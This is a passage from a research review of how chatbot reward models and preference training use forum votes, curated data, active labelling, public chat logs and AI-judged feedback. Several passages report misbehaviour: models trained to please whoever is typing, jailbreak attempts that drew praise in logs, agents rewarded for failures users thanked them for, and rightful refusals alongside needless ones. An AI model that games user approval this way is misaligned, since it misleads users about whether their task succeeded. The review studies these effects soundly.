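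A popular chatbot's owner therefore has far more prompts than it can use for reinforcement learning. Its logs should be more valuable for training the reward model, where variety matters, if someone can judge the replies. A program can do this for mathematics. Results for human preferences were less encouraging. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller of two reward models produced the better chatbot. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

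### Fifteen million forum votes

Public forums contain an enormous number of human judgements that chatbot companies don't own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million of these pairs.

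How much the votes helped depended on what the reward model had to recognize.

| Task | Effect of more forum votes |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and answers that miss the point | Steady improvement at all model sizes |
| Recognizing correct answers in code, mathematics and similar fields | None at 1.5 billion parameters, some at 7 billion, improvement on all six tests at 72 billion |
| Predicting which reply people or GPT-4 liked better | No lasting improvement at any size, and sometimes a decline |

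The third row is closest to what users' ratings capture, since one of its tests uses votes from Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to style. Early in training, their reward models relied heavily on length. They were right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when voters preferred the shorter one. More data gradually raised the second figure without lowering the first. But as the models stopped favouring long answers, their choices diverged from those of judges who do favour them. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results a lot on Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, but hardly at all on trained annotators' choices. Even after the correction, more forum data didn't help, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

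So public votes can teach a reward model a lot about which answers are correct, and rather less about which ones chatbot users will like. A second experiment shows that they help with both. The team took 72-billion-parameter models with and without the forum training and trained them further on ordinary preference data. With only 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, the forum training raised accuracy on Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%. A model without the forum training reached 68.1% with 800,000 ordinary comparisons, so the forum votes closed a bit more than half of the gap. On a mathematics test, they closed about three quarters of the corresponding gap.

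Forum votes also helped a company that already had its own preference data. Wang and colleagues worked with Alibaba's Qwen team, whose in-house reward model improved when they trained it on forum votes first. The chatbot they trained with that reward model gained one to eight points on five internal tests, most in programming and least in answering open questions.

### What curation adds

StackExchange voters often know the subject, and the sites have had years to collect their votes. Most preference data is messier. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and found that adding them in bulk barely helped. In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set.

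They then cleaned the data in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a sample under strict rules. The team looked for checked pairs that the current reward model got wrong, searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, and had language models label those, using human judgments of similar cases as examples. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. The second stage, which used no human annotators, kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward models trained so far and sent many of the others to language models to judge again. This left 26 million pairs.

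Reward models improved with more of the cleaned data. About 290,000 preference pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best open one at the time, which had 70 billion. The finished version averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks in July 2025, against 73.8% for that older model. It scored 77.3% on Arena votes, up from 64.2%, so public data can help a great deal in predicting what chatbot users like. Some of the public conversations may have closely resembled the ones in the test, which would inflate the result.

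Putting the pairs rejected during cleaning back in with their labels reversed improved the reward model further, so many of the original labels must have been wrong. Under the theory set out earlier, random errors would only have slowed learning.

People made most of the difference in the first round of cleaning. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. The language models dated from 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. Liu and colleagues also varied what the annotators had to work with:

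| Annotators' aids | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 0.4 points |
| The same, with notes on the task and on what a good reply needs | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other AI models | 3.2 points |

A chatbot user choosing between two replies is in roughly the position described in the first row, except that the user knows what the request was for. On these benchmarks, which emphasize correctness, checking helped several times as much as an unaided opinion. The cheapest labels a company can collect may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy, even if they are a good guide to what people enjoy reading.

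### Asking about the right pairs

A developer can also choose which comparisons to ask for. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind present a method that needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They started from Hou and colleagues' finding that using more prompts in reinforcement learning helped little, which they misdescribe as a finding about more preference data.

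They started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and compared four ways of collecting and using labels.

| Method | Which two replies the rater compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two by the original model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two by the latest retrained model | After every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two picked at random from 16 by the current model | After every 64 labels |
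| Exploration | The most informative two of 16 by the current model | After every 64 labels |

The offline method's comparisons soon stop being on-policy, because the chatbot changes and they don't. Updating after every 64 labels keeps them on-policy throughout.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse, with performance rising for a while and then falling sharply. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal for each reply. Without the nudge, the signal is the reply's chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives reply A a 70% chance of beating reply B, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2, and training makes A more likely and B less likely. A nudge of 0.01 would change these signals to +0.21 and −0.19. They developed their methods by trial and error, and they justify the nudge by its results. Lowering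 the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the chatbot also addressed the collapse, but reduced performance.

Finding informative pairs requires some estimate of where the reward model is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which together add less than 5% to its size. Each network predicts the rater's choice, using a part that learns from the labels and a fixed random part that keeps the predictions from all becoming the same. For every prompt, the chatbot writes 16 replies, which make 120 possible pairs, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

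Choosing the pairs on which the networks disagree most is different from choosing the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. If half of the 100 networks give A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%, the rater's answer will show which half is badly wrong. If all 100 give A a 50% chance, the average prediction is the same, but the answer would teach them little. In one example, the task is to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Ordinary sampling wastes labels on nearly identical responses, like the two ChatGPT replies that Lambert reproduces.

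### The thousandfold gain

The paper's most striking number is a forecast. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate against the original model with a curve,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between methods. They then extended the curves and predicted that exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion.

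The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the forecast assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as much data. The forecast also depends heavily on $b$. For the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to become a thousandfold saving at a million, $b$ for exploration must be about 2.2 times as large as $b$ for the offline method. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold. That would still be remarkable, but because a small change in the fit changes the forecast so much, it is best taken only as a sign that the advantage grows.

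Even the measured tenfold saving is relative to the offline method, which a large company would be unlikely to use. The periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one. Lambert describes paid annotation as already arriving in weekly batches, which allows periodic retraining, so a company that works this way has less to gain from switching.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give some idea of how much choosing pairs helps when every method collects new comparisons during training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on public prompts, with a public reward model as the rater. After three rounds, their method had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in training, against 72.5% for the same procedure without deliberate exploration. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language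 model as the judge, their method scored 41.6, against 36.1 without deliberate exploration. These gains are modest, though the method differs from Google DeepMind's and three rounds are few.

### Who gains from needing fewer labels

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, all the ratings came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback. The same model judged the final win rates. The result therefore measures how well the chatbot learned to please one simulated rater, without the disagreement or careless ratings of real users. The 20,000 labels also don't include the human feedback that had to be collected to train the simulated rater.

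The 200,000 training prompts also came from inside Google, from a repository the company routinely uses for post-training. Asghari and colleagues don't say how many came from users. Since each label used a different prompt, needing fewer labels also meant needing fewer prompts. But they didn't test public prompts, so the experiment can't show whether an outsider could get the same result with WildChat.

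Needing fewer labels mostly helps developers who have to pay for them. If a careful comparison takes three minutes, 20,000 comparisons take 1,000 hours, or one week's work for 25 people. A developer with no users could afford that but would struggle to pay for 200,000.

Online collection suits a company with a large audience. At 1.2 million ratings a week, 64 new ones would arrive about every half minute, at any hour and in many languages. Annotators can work online too, but the developer has to keep supplying them with replies from a constantly changing model, and their prompts will be less varied than users'.

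But a company has reasons not to do this with the public. It would have to release a model that changed every few seconds or minutes, with no time to test each version for safety. The most informative pairs also often include a reply that may well be wrong, as with "positive" and "Neutral", which might bother a user who wanted an answer, though not a paid rater. The company could collect labels from only a small group of users, which would be enough to get 20,000. Having hundreds of millions of other users would then make little difference to the number of labels, though it might still help in choosing the prompts.

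### A pair that helps one model can harm another

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model trained on it, whereas the discussion so far has treated that value as fixed.

The direct way to value a pair would be to train the model with and without it and compare the results. That would take one training run per pair, so they estimated the difference with an *influence function*. Learning from a pair changes the model's parameters. The pair's influence is positive if that change also improves the model's predictions on a separate set of validation pairs, and negative if it makes them worse.

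Researchers computed the influence of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the public dataset judged by GPT-4, on two small models, and split the pairs into three equal groups. Training on the group with the lowest influence made predictions on new pairs worse, while training on the middle group improved them steadily. Surprisingly, the middle group also did better than the group with the highest influence, which made the models very confident about a few pairs but worse on many others.

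The calculation took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues devised a shortcut that took five minutes. The shortcut takes two quick measurements of each pair and keeps the pair if both fall in the middle of their range. The first is how much better a copy of the model handles the pair after training on the validation pairs. The second is how strongly the current model favours the preferred reply. The researchers then trained larger models on the selected pairs and had a language model compare their replies with those from before preference training.

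| Training data from UltraFeedback | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| A random 64% | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| The 64% selected for that model | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Only the pairs that the selection dropped | 64.3% | 54.8% |

These win rates are on UltraFeedback's own test prompts. The pairs selected for different models overlapped only in part, and more within model families than between them, which supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model. "Harm" is a little strong for most of the dropped pairs, since a model trained only on them usually still beat its earlier self. But on one other set of test prompts, Qwen3-8B was slightly worse after training on them, winning only 46.9% of comparisons. The work covers a single dataset and models of up to eight billion parameters, and the effect may be different in the much larger models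 that companies sell.

A preference pair collected to improve one model may do nothing for another, and no single cleaned-up collection can be the best choice for every developer. Developers that rely on public datasets therefore have a reason not to use them whole, and they can easily filter the same data again for each model they train.

The finding also lowers the value of old private data. A company's ratings from two years ago compare replies from a model it has since replaced, and some of those pairs will now be useless or harmful for training. The company can run the same filter over them. It can also ask its users to rate the new model's replies, whereas a developer without users has to pay people to do so.

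## Experiments that train on public logs of real conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million real conversations, and anyone can train on them. They have no thumbs ratings, so the only evidence of what users thought of a response is what they typed next. Several teams have used these datasets to improve small open models. The most useful experiments compare training the same model on the same prompts with and without the users' reactions, which comes close to measuring how much the reactions help.

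### What counts as a reaction

Researchers have reached very different estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat users' messages. Excluding opening requests, they found that users tried the same task again with some feedback in about 36% of messages. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used another model and a stricter definition, and found complaints in only 17%. Both teams found praise in fewer than 2%.

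The two teams also interpret similar messages in opposite ways. One WildChat user asked what wearing a hood meant in an apparently fictional world, and then asked how that world's social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as a sign that the first reply left something out. Peng and colleagues generally count a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", a sign that the reply was good. Either interpretation could be right for a given user, and researchers can't ask the user which one is.

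One early approach was to find replies that users had praised and train a model to imitate them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read a sample of 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found feedback in 77. They then had a language model search the whole dataset, but only 58 of the 134 passages it flagged in the sample were really feedback. The researchers trained three models on 8,448 replies that had apparently earned praise, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had only been trained to predict text, so imitating almost any collection of chatbot replies would probably have helped.

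Training a model to imitate logged replies can make it worse if it is already a good assistant. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce the replies in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that Shi and colleagues selected for signs of user satisfaction and dissatisfaction. The model's score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies with a reference model's, and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Some of the logged replies came from GPT-3.5, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. So if these logs can still improve a modern model, the improvement has to come from the users' prompts and reactions.

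### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method uses the logged reply only as something to correct. A chatbot can usually write a better reply after reading a user's complaint, and the method trains the model to write that better reply without first seeing the complaint.

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The procedure first calculates how likely the model was to write each token of that reply (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). It then adds the objection to the prompt, presented as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculates the same probabilities again. The training signal for each token is the difference between the logarithms of the two:

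$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_i$, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token.

Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% at first, but only 3% with the objection in its context. The signal is $\log(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3, so training makes a comma there much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 70% to 75%, its signal is only +0.07, and training hardly changes it. Training therefore mainly corrects the part of the reply that broke the instruction, whereas training on a thumbs-down would normally make the whole reply less likely, including the correct answer.

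The method needs no reward model, and nobody has to write a better reply. It also handles messages that aren't feedback fairly well. When a user who had asked for an email then asked "What is 27*4?", the two sets of probabilities were almost the same, so the exchange had little effect on the model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole reply equals on average the value the user privately places on it, minus a correction term. The proof assumes that users choose their next message according to how much it benefits them, and that the model draws exactly the right statistical conclusion from that message. If these assumptions held, the method would train the model to please whoever is typing. The researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

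Researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges. They also trained one of the models separately on 14,000 random conversations from WildChat.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
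| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised training, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after preference training, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

These tests mostly measure how well a model follows instructions. A program scores IFEval, and language models judge the other two. Qwen3-8B improved on every test, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Olmo3's gains there amount to one or two prompts. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the team tuned the learning rate on that model.

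Training on unfiltered conversations roughly halved Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval and slightly lowered its score on hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. A company with billions of messages could discard most of them and still have enough to train on. Learning from users did not make the model less truthful, at least at this scale. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stayed at about 36.5%.

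Kleine Buening and colleagues did not run a control that replaced the user's message with a general hint, such as an instruction to take more care. Part of the gain may therefore come from the prompts and from giving the model a second look at each reply, rather than from what the user wrote.

### Rewriting the reply that drew the complaint

Jin and colleagues did include controls of this kind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in two ways.

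In *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises a reply to address the user's complaint. DPO then trains it to prefer the revision to the original. In the control, the model answers the request again without seeing the complaint or the earlier reply.

*User-based rewards* can also use requests where the user didn't complain. A language model uses everything a user has written to summarize their preferences in up to five points. Llama then writes 64 replies to each request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them using the summary. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair. The control uses the same prompts and reward model without the summary.

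For their main test, WildChat UserEval, Jin and colleagues set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model simulated each user and chose between the new model's reply and the one ChatGPT had originally given.

| Training | WildChat UserEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites that ignore the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
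| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the user's preferences | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on users' judgements. On the test of pleasing particular people, the complaints added 5.7 points and the summaries 3.4. On the two general tests, they added at most 1.2. A developer with WildChat's prompts and a good reward model would have got nearly all of the improvement on the general tests without using what users said about the replies.

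Ten human participants also compared the trained models with the original Llama, and preferred the trained models 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The participants did not compare the trained models with the controls, so these results measure the effect of the whole procedure, not just the effect of users' reactions.

The complaints also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if the reward model scored it below the original, and applied several other quality checks, most of which used the same scores. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filters and 2.5 without them. The method therefore relied on a reward model trained on other people's preferences to select which users' complaints to use.

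They also report a gain in reasoning, with the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. There was no public log of people working through hard problems with a chatbot, so they simulated one. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step, and turned the marks into messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". A model can apparently learn a good deal from being told only where it went wrong. But annotators had found these errors, and a user who needs help with a problem often could not do the same.

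*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used complaints more simply. Each training pair had a reply that had displeased a user as the rejected half and a fresh reply from the model in training as the preferred half. The researchers also ran much the same recipe on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had judged the replies, so real complaints can be compared with synthetic labels. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.7 to 51.7 with real complaints and to 50.9 with GPT-4's judgements. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1 to 58.4 and 59.3 respectively. These are the best results from a few training rounds, so differences of a point mean little. On this evidence, real complaints were about as good as synthetic labels. Much of the improvement in both experiments may also have come from pushing the model away from older models' replies, regardless of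 who had disliked them.

### A reward model built from reactions

A reward model trained on many user complaints can score replies that no user has seen. Peng and colleagues built one, WildReward, from WildChat alone. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to assign each reply to one of four levels based on the user's next message: rejected outright, corrected, engaged with, or clearly liked. After dropping the unclear cases, they had 186,000 labelled replies.

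These labels don't come in pairs, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply. WildReward estimates three probabilities for each reply: that the user's reaction will be better than rejection, better than correction, and better than engagement. The reward is one plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is between "corrected" and "engaged with". Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the reward has the same meaning for every prompt. Across different conversations, WildReward was much better than conventional reward models at separating replies that drew good reactions from those that drew bad ones, although the same labelling procedure produced both the training set and the test set.

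Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, some of them almost nine times as large.

| Test | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a general test | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Predicting people's preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Picking correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| RM-Bench Hard, where style misleads | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

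WildReward, a reward model trained on users' reactions, was good at recognising what is true and poor at predicting what people like, the reverse of what one might expect. Peng and colleagues suggest that people complain about long, wrong answers, so their reactions teach the model not to reward style. That may be right, but WildReward also started from Qwen3, which is newer than the starting points of the models it was compared with. Peng and colleagues did not train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison, and they left out Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already beaten the best older open reward model.

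The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another public dataset, using WildReward to choose the best and worst of eight new replies to each prompt. Llama's average score over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, one of the conventional reward models. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 33.1 to 41.3, compared with 37.9 with ArmoRM. It also improved on mathematics. A reward model based only on users' reactions in public logs can therefore improve a language model. But ArmoRM came last of the nine reward models at picking correct answers, so beating it doesn't show that reactions are better than ordinary preference data.

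Users often complained when ChatGPT had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained the four-billion-parameter model with and without the corrections, and tested it on pairs where the right choice was to refuse. It chose the refusal 90.4% of the time when trained with the corrections, compared with 28.5% without them.

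So a very small number of complaints can make a reward model's preferences conflict with a developer's principles. But correcting the complaints also reduced the model's preference for the helpful reply on harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction seems to have removed some of the users' good advice about needless refusals along with the bad advice.

### The dispute over noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, doubted that implicit feedback was worth much for training. They took prompts whose original replies had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, either answer the prompt afresh or rewrite the old reply in light of the complaint. They trained two older seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new replies. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for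 the test, and on a sample of 500 of WildBench's longer and more complex requests. The table gives the results for prompts from WildChat.

| GPT-4o-mini's replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
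| Rewrites guided by the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones, and Mistral did much worse on those. With prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints leads a model to guess at wishes the user has not expressed, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it is long and precise.

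They also found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for the wrong reasons. In both logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M many of them were attempts to get round a model's safety training. When they trained Vicuna on LMSYS-Chat-1M by simply rewarding replies that drew praise and penalising those that drew complaints, its MT-Bench score did not change and its WildBench score fell.

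Some of the noise, however, came from the researchers' tools. When the classifier that Liu and colleagues used to find feedback flagged a message in hand-labelled conversations, it was right about 61% of the time. Their main comparison was also slightly uneven. To use the complaint, GPT-4o-mini had to rewrite a weak model's reply, and starting from that reply may have made its answer worse. It wrote the fresh answers without seeing that reply.

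In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded that the feedback is good and the judges are at fault. Their comparison of revisions made with and without the user's complaint, introduced earlier, is fairer in this respect because both revisions started from the same original reply. For 1,000 complaints from real conversations, another model checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem. Seeing the complaint raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models that wrote revisions, and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

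A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually chose the revision made without the complaint as better overall. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The result on real conversations is weaker than it looks. The judge never saw the complaint, and the check for success was whether the revision did what the user wanted. A revision written using that request has an obvious advantage on this check, whether or not the request made the reply better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the check with human readers on a small sample and found low agreement, 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance. Random mistakes by the checker would have hidden part of a real difference rather than created one. But a checker that rewards any visible response to the complaint would exaggerate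 the difference, and agreement this low does not rule that out.

The sample also includes only the 47.9% of complaints that another model judged would improve the answer for other users. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, doesn't show how to answer the next person who asks for pasta. Out of every 100 complaints, including the excluded ones, about 9 led to a generally useful fix that the larger model would not have made unaided, and about 13 did for the smaller model. The excluded complaints could still help a chatbot adapt to the person who made them.

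Their artificial cases are more convincing because the error is known. They took good replies to hard questions and planted one error in each. In one, a database command that should have deleted only inactive accounts deleted every account. Human readers agreed well with the automatic check on these cases (0.81). The complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. The same kind of judge recognised the error almost every time when it compared the damaged reply with the original. It seems to miss the error when the two replies also differ in style.

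The artificial cases also roughly show how much a written complaint adds to a thumbs-down. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the errors with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what was wrong, and 80.8% when told how to fix it.

This only partly overturns Liu and colleagues' result. A judge that overlooks corrections could hide a gain, but it would not by itself turn a gain into Mistral's 20-point loss on WildBench. When Liu and colleagues showed a reward model the complaint, it still chose the rewrite over the fresh answer only 48% of the time. Without the complaint, it chose the rewrite 19% of the time, so hiding the complaint does make feedback look much worse than it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but Liu and colleagues had trouble turning better replies into a better model.

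The reply to Liu and colleagues matters most for synthetic data. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it picked the corrected reply 87.7% of the time for errors it could have fixed by itself, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with the user's help. If models tend to miss the same faults when judging as when writing, preference data from AI judges will be least reliable where a user's complaint would add most. Paid annotators may not easily fill the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave up on checking the judge's choices by hand because these long replies were so hard for people to compare. A user who runs faulty code, however, soon finds out that it doesn't work.

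Better models may have less to learn from user complaints. The complaints helped Gemini 3 Flash less than Qwen3-8B, both on real conversations and on planted errors, because the stronger model found more of the faults itself. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the faults that remain in the best current models are likely to be harder for users to spot too.

### Thanks for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions to its own work. Very small versions of Qwen3 carried out 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. Kongsilp ran 127 of these experiments, some covering a simulated year.

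In an online shopping task, the users knew whether they had got the right product. One version of the judge wrongly classified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of the five models stayed close for two weeks to the results of training on the true outcomes, then slowly declined.

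In a customer-service task, the users could see the conversation but not whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but because users had thanked the agent even when it failed, 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. Likewise, a tenant who thanks a chatbot for a letter that misstates the law doesn't know about the mistake, so a judge can't detect it from the thanks, however carefully it reads them.

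The first version of Kongsilp's judge was trained mainly on labels from Peng and colleagues. It classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. Public logs seem to contain few messages in which a user politely gives up, or few that anyone has labelled as failures. The simulated users were written to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often real people do.

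### Old conversations with other models

The users in these logs were reacting to outdated models. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more than half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that Liu and colleagues used were with Vicuna-13B, a small early chatbot. The reactions are therefore off-policy for every model trained on them. When Kleine Buening and colleagues train Qwen3 on a complaint about GPT-3.5, they may be lowering the probability of a phrase that Qwen3 would never have used, without correcting Qwen3's own faults.

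Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping the users' messages and having Llama write new replies to replace ChatGPT's. The new replies are on-policy, but the users' complaints were about the old ones. If a user told ChatGPT that its answer was too long, that complaint now follows an answer by Llama that may be short.

Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that training without feedback on a model's new replies could lose much of the benefit. When Llama wrote all its replies before training began, scores from the reward model WildReward raised its average by only 0.5 points, from 58.1 to 58.6. When Llama wrote new replies throughout training, the gain was 4.5 points. A reward model can score those new replies, but a public log contains no user reactions to them. Companies that collect complaints about their current model, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor does, do get such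 reactions. Experiments on public logs therefore probably underestimate what a complaint is worth to the company that receives it.

These experiments may also underestimate the value of quantity. Their training sets range from about 8,000 to 186,000 replies. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users typed one usable complaint a week, OpenAI would collect as many complaints as WildReward has examples in little more than a day. Peng and colleagues found that their reward model was still improving as they added data, but the theory and the scaling studies suggest that each further addition would help less.

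The variety of users mattered as well as the number of messages. With datasets of equal size, Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues got a better chatbot from 1,268 users than from 10. These results favour companies with many varied users over those that rely on a small panel. They are much weaker evidence that hundreds of millions of users are better than the many thousands whose conversations are already public, because neither team could test that scale.

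## Experiments that train on synthetic data and written principles

Public logs hold no reactions to a new model's replies, but another model can judge those replies within seconds. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a judgement by a leading model at less than a cent. Matching the 1.2 million weekly ratings guessed at earlier for ChatGPT would therefore cost a rival less than $12,000 a week. So a developer without users can easily get as many judgements as it needs, if a model's judgements are good enough.

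### From a principle to a training signal

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. Its "constitution" was a list of principles written by people, for example that an answer should be truthful and not encourage violence. A model applied the list in two ways.

It first used the principles to improve replies. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter, and the model's draft says a weak legal claim is certain to succeed. The procedure has the model criticise the draft against one principle, here truthfulness, and then rewrite it. It can repeat this with other principles. The developer then trains the model to write the final version on its first attempt.

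The model also produced preference data. It was given a prompt, two replies labelled A and B, and a principle, and it chose the better reply. If it gave "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, reply A became the preferred one. The rest of RLHF was unchanged. Models used as judges now usually write out their reasoning before they choose.

Lambert credits UltraFeedback (2023) with setting off the spread of DPO. LIMA (2023) tested how little data would be enough by training a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, with no preference data.

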